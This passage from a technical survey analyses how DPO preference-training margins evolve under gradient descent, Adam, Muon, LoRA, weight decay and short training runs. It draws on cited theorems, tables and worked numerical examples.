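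Accuracy may suffer too if training continues too long. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study high-dimensional data whose labels come from a logistic model. For a log-linear policy, this corresponds to Bradley-Terry preferences with a linear reward. They prove that the expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable value with suitable early stopping, but diverges if training continues indefinitely.

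Their result on classification error counts more heavily against the max-margin limit. Early stopping gets close to the lowest possible error with polynomially many samples, while any method that fits all the training labels, including the max-margin solution, can need exponentially many. So when judgements are noisy, a wide margin on the training pairs can be worse than an imperfect fit.

### Guarantees after finitely many steps

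In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) prove a theorem about DPO on new data for short training runs. They analyse one-token answers and train only the last layer, so the margins are linear in the weights. Their prompts form two clusters for each concept, for example statements that fit a personality trait and statements that don't. The clusters are narrow, and different concepts point in orthogonal directions.

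Under further conditions on how often concepts share answers and on the number of examples, they prove that after a time proportional to the number of concepts divided by β², every training margin probably lies between 0.03 and 1.1. Every pair's weight is then still between a quarter and a half, so the theorem describes an early stage, when the update has hardly begun to favour the hard pairs. It doesn't involve the max-margin limit.

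At that time the share of new pairs with a negative or zero margin is at most

2CQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6),

where C is the number of concepts and Q the number of examples per cluster. For a single concept this drops below 1, and so begins to exclude anything, only when Q exceeds about 5.6 billion. Im and Li also derive a tighter version. The simplified bound is more useful for its qualitative predictions: more examples per concept help, and more concepts slow learning down.

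Im and Li tested the second prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on between 1 and 16 personas from an Anthropic dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each persona and 500 that don't. With more personas, the margins grew more slowly on both training statements and new ones. The model's internal representations also matched the assumption of nearly orthogonal concepts, once a component shared by all statements was subtracted. For longer answers, they worked out how the margins change but did not prove a guarantee. They later extended the approach to feedback with wrong labels and to other losses, including IPO, with a guarantee that depends on the noise rate.

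### From margins to generated text

A large gap on a pair does limit how often the model writes the rejected response. The chosen response has a probability of at most 1, so the definition of h implies

π(y_l | x) ≤ e^(−h) · π_ref(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_w | x).

In the example with "blue" at 0.6 and "green" at 0.03, a gap of 5 keeps the probability of "green" below 0.034%. For an answer of 250 tokens, this kind of bound is of little use, because it applies only to one exact string, which the model would almost never have produced anyway. It does not cover a light paraphrase with the same fault. No gap, however large, puts a lower limit on the probability of the chosen response.

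The limit makes this worse in a log-linear policy. As the weights grow along ŵ, the policy puts nearly all its probability on the responses to a prompt with the highest score ŵ·φ(x, y) among all possible responses, not only those in the data. The training pairs constrain ŵ through differences between recorded responses, so the highest-scoring response may be one that no judge has compared with anything. This is how "good good" beat "good day" in the bag-of-words example. Held-out pairs from the same sources as the training pairs can't reveal the problem, since they too test only how the model ranks text that someone else wrote. Finding it requires sampling from the model and judging the samples.

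## How optimisers, deep networks and short runs change the picture

Almost no DPO run meets the conditions of the theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which describes plain gradient descent on a linear model, run for unlimited time without weight decay. Developers mostly train deep networks with Adam or one of its variants. They often train only small adapter matrices, and they stop after a few epochs. Some of these choices change the limit, and others end the run long before it reaches the limit.

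### The optimiser decides which margin becomes widest

Soudry and colleagues showed that the limiting direction depends on the optimiser. They took 16 points in a plane, stretched one axis by a factor of 20 and trained for two million epochs. Gradient descent tended to the max-margin direction, with or without momentum, while Adam separated the points in a different direction.

The difference comes from how step length is measured. Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, up or down, which lowers the loss fastest for a given ℓ∞ length (the size of a vector's largest entry). On linearly separable data, each such method tends to the widest margin under its own measure of length. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*,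 credit this result to a 2018 paper by Gunasekar and colleagues. They also note that dividing the whole gradient by its length changes only the speed along the path, at least for infinitely small steps.

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so late in training it behaves much like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam reaches the maximum ℓ∞ margin on linearly separable data. Their theorem assumes gradients over the full dataset and learning rates that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. It also omits the small stability constant that Adam normally adds to the denominator.

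In the programming example, where the difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 2), increasing either weight always lowers the loss. Sign descent therefore raises both weights equally and moves along (1, 1), which is 18.4° from the Euclidean max-margin direction (1, 1/2). Every vector (1, c) with c between 1/2 and 1 attains the maximum ℓ∞ margin here, so the ℓ∞ problem alone doesn't determine the direction.

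The stability constant in Adam's denominator changes the limit again. Once the gradient entries are much smaller than this constant, the denominator is nearly fixed and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum, which converges to the Euclidean max-margin solution. Zhang and colleagues leave the constant out because its default, 10⁻⁸, is negligible in most training, but this is less certain for large models. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 8 billion parameters has entries of about 10⁻⁵. These fall to 10⁻⁸ when the pairs' weights in the gradient have shrunk about a thousandfold, at margins near 8.

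Batch size also affects the direction Adam converges to. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step. Adam's denominator tracks the square of the summed gradient when each step uses the full dataset, but the sum of the squared gradients when each step uses one example. That sum can be large even where the examples' gradients cancel. The limit of single-example Adam therefore depends on the data. If every entry of an example has the same absolute value, as in (2, 2, 2, −2), the denominators are nearly equal across the weights, and Adam converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Baek and colleagues found that single-example Adam ended up closer to the Euclidean solution than full-batch Adam did.

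By contrast, they proved that Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, keeps its ℓ∞ limit at any batch size if the averaging is long enough. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) gives a related result for normalised methods with momentum. These methods reach an approximately maximal margin, and the shortfall vanishes as the batch grows or the momentum parameter approaches 1.

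Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, sets all the singular values of the update to 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) showed that Muon with this step computed exactly maximises the margin relative to the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. Implementations approximate the step with five rounds of a polynomial iteration and a stability constant of 10⁻⁷. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that the approximate version tends to the Euclidean max-margin direction instead.

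The proof shows that for very small gradients the approximate update is nearly proportional to the gradient. The polynomial has slope 3.4445 at zero, so five rounds multiply a tiny singular value by about 485, and the update becomes gradient descent with a learning rate 4.9 billion times larger. The theorem's step-size condition therefore allows a learning rate of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the logistic loss and data of length at most 1. The result is correct about the limit, but gradients in a practical run may never become small enough for it to apply.

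| Method on separable linear data | Limit |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Euclidean max-margin |
| Full-batch Adam, no stability constant | ℓ∞ max-margin |
| Full-batch Adam with a stability constant | Euclidean max-margin |
| Adam on single examples, no stability constant | depends on the data |
| Exact Muon | spectral max-margin |
| Muon as implemented | Euclidean max-margin |

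### Faster growth, and less influence for beta

Under gradient descent, margins grow like log t because the steps shrink with the gradient, but Adam's steps don't have to shrink. In the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the loss falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates, so the smallest margin grows in proportion to that sum. The margin grows like √t if the learning rate falls like 1/√t, and like log t only if the learning rate falls as fast as 1/t.

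The direction also converges faster. The best guaranteed rate for the ℓ∞ margin is about t^(−1/3), compared with 1/log t for gradient descent. But the bound is proportional to the number of weights, so with a billion weights, ignoring other constants, it becomes informative only after about 10²⁷ steps.

In a short run, Adam's running average of squared gradients limits the acceleration. With the usual setting β₂ = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. Suppose a lone pair produces large gradients for 50 steps and almost none afterwards. By step 2,000, Adam's estimate of the gradient's size has fallen only about elevenfold, whereas a margin increase of 10 shrinks the pair's gradient by a factor of 22,000. The lone pair's steps therefore shrink too, and its margin growth slows down again.

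This makes it unlikely that Adam's rescaling alone produced the gap of 1,540 that Xu and colleagues measured. More plausibly, hard pairs kept the updates large, and those updates also widened the gap on easy pairs through the shared parameters.

Adam cancels most of β's scaling of the gradient, so β acts mainly through each pair's weight, σ(−βh), which shrinks as the gap h grows. The gaps initially grow at about the same speed for every β, so a pair trained with a smaller β keeps its weight for longer.

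This cancellation weakens when the gradients are small relative to the stability constant, which is a likely reason why Kruzhilov's models with β of one millionth or less hardly changed.

### A separate clock for each pair

Xu and colleagues trained with AdamW but derived their growth law for gradient flow. To connect the two, they argue that Adam only reparameterises time. They write Adam's motion as −P∇L, where P is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. If g is the gradient of one pair's gap h, then

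dh/dt = (gᵀPg) · βσ(−βh).

The factor gᵀPg is positive, so it can change how fast the gap moves but not its direction. It also can't change the value at which the gap stops changing, so label smoothing and IPO keep their finite targets for a single pair.

For one pair this is mostly right, although the formula leaves out momentum, which can carry a gap past its target. Even with a positive factor, the gap grows without bound only if the factor sums to infinity over time, which can't happen if the learning rate falls to zero at a fixed step. The growth also isn't logarithmic in general, because P grows as the gradient shrinks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the rate can change, although their main text says the trajectory keeps its functional form.

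The argument doesn't carry over to the direction of the weights. In the programming example, the two pairs don't affect each other's margins. Gradient flow scales both weights' gradients equally, and w₂/w₁ tends to 1/2. Adam scales each weight's gradient by a different number, which changes the path the weights follow, and in the sign-descent limit the ratio stays at 1. Multiplying the whole gradient by a single positive number would have preserved the path.

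Xu and colleagues limit their claim to the scalar factor and exclude interference between pairs. With Adam, the direction changes even without interference. Their argument therefore supports the claim that DPO has no finite target for a single pair, but it doesn't support using the Euclidean max-margin direction for a model trained with Adam.

### Where the linear approximation breaks down

Sasaki and Sato caution that their linearisation may not hold throughout the training of a large model. One reason it can fail is that a token's log-probability can't exceed zero. Suppose a chosen response contains a token with probability 0.6, in a context that the rejected response doesn't share. If training raises the token's score by 5 relative to the alternatives, a first-order expansion predicts that its log-probability rises by 2.0, but the actual rise is 0.51.

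For a rejected token with the same initial probability, lowering the score by 5 reduces the log-probability by 4.1, while the expansion again predicts a reduction of 2.0. So as training proceeds, the chosen token's gradient shrinks and the rejected token's gradient grows to as much as 2.5 times its initial size. The pair difference vector therefore turns towards the rejected response, while it stays fixed in the linearised model.

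Experiments on image classifiers suggest that a linearised model is most reliable early in training. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) describes work by Lee and colleagues in which networks at first closely matched their linearised versions. The match was better in wider networks and weakened as the features changed.

### Theorems for deep networks

Some results avoid linearisation by assuming that the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its parameters by any positive number α multiplies its output by α^L, for some fixed L. A network with L layers, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias terms has this property.

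Gronich and Vardi recount two results for such networks. Lyu and Li proved that gradient descent can only approach directions that satisfy the KKT conditions of the max-margin problem, and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved that the direction does converge. According to Diaz-Rodriguez, Lyu and Li also saw a smoothed version of the margin keep growing in small image classifiers.

The transformers behind current language models are not homogeneous. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, and the two scale differently with the weights. Layer normalisation cancels any rescaling of its input, and larger attention weights make the attention more selective instead of just scaling the output.

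DPO adds another obstacle, because the log-odds between a chosen and a rejected response are not generally a homogeneous function of the parameters. A homogeneous function is zero when all parameters are zero. But a language model with all parameters at zero gives every token the same probability, so shorter responses are more probable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the log-odds of a chosen response of 250 tokens over a rejected one of 150 would be about −1,150.

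*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* relaxes homogeneity to near-homogeneity, which admits residual connections and some non-homogeneous activations, and shows that the normalised margin then rises almost steadily. Gronich and Vardi keep homogeneity but extend the theory to other optimisers. They show that for smooth homogeneous networks, which exclude ordinary ReLU networks, Adam without the stability constant tends to KKT points of the ℓ∞ max-margin problem. Exact Muon tends to KKT points of the max-margin problem whose norm is the largest spectral norm of any layer. Both results assume that the parameter direction converges to one with a positive margin and that the learning rate decays fast enough.

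Even a theorem that covered transformers would help little in understanding a typical DPO run, because these results concern the direction of all the parameters, including the pretrained weights. The limiting direction would describe the model only once the change made by DPO was much larger than those weights.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA changes a weight matrix by adding a product BA of two thin matrices. When gradient descent trains B and A, the margin is defined relative to the norms of these factors, which gives a different margin for the product. The smallest value of (‖B‖² + ‖A‖²)/2 over all factorisations M = BA is the nuclear norm of M, the sum of its singular values. A bias towards factors with small norms therefore becomes a bias towards a product with a small nuclear norm, which favours low rank.

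Soudry and colleagues report a theorem that, under additional assumptions about convergence, gradient descent on a factorised matrix with the exponential loss tends to the max-margin solution for the nuclear norm.

A single pair can show the contrast. Suppose its difference matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, an example Wu and colleagues use for Muon.

| Training method | Diagonal of the limiting update, up to scale |
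|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the full matrix | 2, 1 |
| Exact Muon on the full matrix | 1, 1 |
| Gradient descent on two factors | 1, 0 |

The last result follows from the dynamics if both factors start as the same diagonal matrix, with positive entries a and b. The margin is then proportional to 2a² + b², so a grows at twice the relative rate of b. This means b² grows only in proportion to a, and becomes negligible compared with a².

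Short runs may not show this preference. LoRA usually starts with B at zero and A at random values, so at first only B changes. While A stays nearly constant, the update BA is linear in B, and gradient descent behaves as the Euclidean theory predicts for features compressed by the random matrix A.

The nuclear-norm limit also assumes gradient descent, but Xu and colleagues trained their adapters with AdamW. Sasaki and Sato's lemma uses gradient flow on all the parameters, so these experiments differ from its setting in both the optimiser and the parameters trained. No theorem cited here gives the limiting direction for adapters trained with AdamW on small batches.

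### Weight decay makes the solution finite

Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The penalty eventually outweighs the gain from a longer w. For a linear model there is exactly one minimum, and it satisfies

λw = Σ σ(−m_i) d_i

when β = 1. For the programming example, this gives:

| λ | Margin, near miss | Margin, minimum | w₂/w₁ | Angle to the max-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
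| 10⁻² | 3.36 | 4.48 | 0.67 | 7.1° |
| 10⁻⁴ | 7.23 | 8.46 | 0.59 | 3.8° |
| 10⁻⁶ | 11.38 | 12.66 | 0.56 | 2.5° |

Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues that the direction of the regularised loss's minimum tends to the max-margin direction as the regularisation strength λ goes to zero. For any fixed λ, the two directions generally differ. The margins grow roughly like log(1/λ), so the angle between the directions shrinks only logarithmically as λ decreases.

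AdamW applies weight decay separately from the normalised gradient step. Near a resting point, the step for each weight has size at most about 1 and balances a decay of λ times the weight, so no weight can settle much beyond 1/λ in magnitude. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (2024) makes this precise. Zhang and colleagues summarise its result as showing that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimising the loss under an ℓ∞ constraint on the weights.

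Weight decay has little effect in a short fine-tuning run. Xu and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the learning rates over 2,000 steps of their schedule add up to about 0.02. With λ = 0.01, weight decay would shrink the weights by about 0.02% over those steps. At the peak rate, it would take about 5 million steps to reach its full effect.

In full fine-tuning, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards the reference model. It would gradually shrink the pretrained weights, including those that DPO training need not change. With LoRA, decay on the adapters pulls the update BA towards zero, which pulls the model back towards the reference.

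### How far a few epochs go

A run of one to three epochs visits each pair at most three times. If plain stochastic gradient descent trains on pairs that share no features, and the first visit raises a pair's margin from 0 to 0.5, the margin is about 1.2 after three visits. This corresponds roughly to β²t = 3 under gradient flow, when the direction in the programming example is still 21° from its limit. At this learning rate, getting within 2.3° would take about a million epochs.

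Real pairs share features, which can make training much faster. Xu and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with batches of four on 11,600 MATH examples, or about one pass, and the average gap reached 465. At β = 0.1 that is a margin of 46, where a typical pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient. But in the GPT-2 models that Sasaki and Sato trained, the top tenth of pairs held only 11% of the total gradient weight after one epoch, so the update was still close to the unweighted sum of the pairs' gradient differences. The number of epochs alone therefore doesn't show how far training has progressed.

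A large average margin isn't enough either, because the max-margin problem depends on the smallest margin. Dohmatob's inequality guarantees that a unit vector lies within 0.1 of the max-margin direction, about 6°, only when its smallest margin is within 0.25% of the maximum achievable. Nobody has reported how close the smallest margin gets to that maximum in a DPO run on a language model.

Gradient descent that stops early ends in a direction between the mean difference vector, which the update follows at first, and the max-margin direction. Stopping at time t has much the same effect as weight decay with λ = 1/t. In the programming example with β = 1, gradient flow at t = 100 is 6.6° from the max-margin direction, and the solution with λ = 0.01 is 7.1° from it. When labels are noisy, stopping early can give a better solution than running to the limit, as Wu, Bartlett and colleagues proved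 for logistic regression.

Adam's first step instead moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of that weight's entry in the mean difference vector. In a short run whose learning rates add up to 0.02, hardly any weight can move by much more than 0.02, so the run searches for a low loss within a small box around the reference model's weights, or around the adapters' initial values if it uses LoRA. The learning-rate schedule therefore limits the distance from the reference even when β doesn't.
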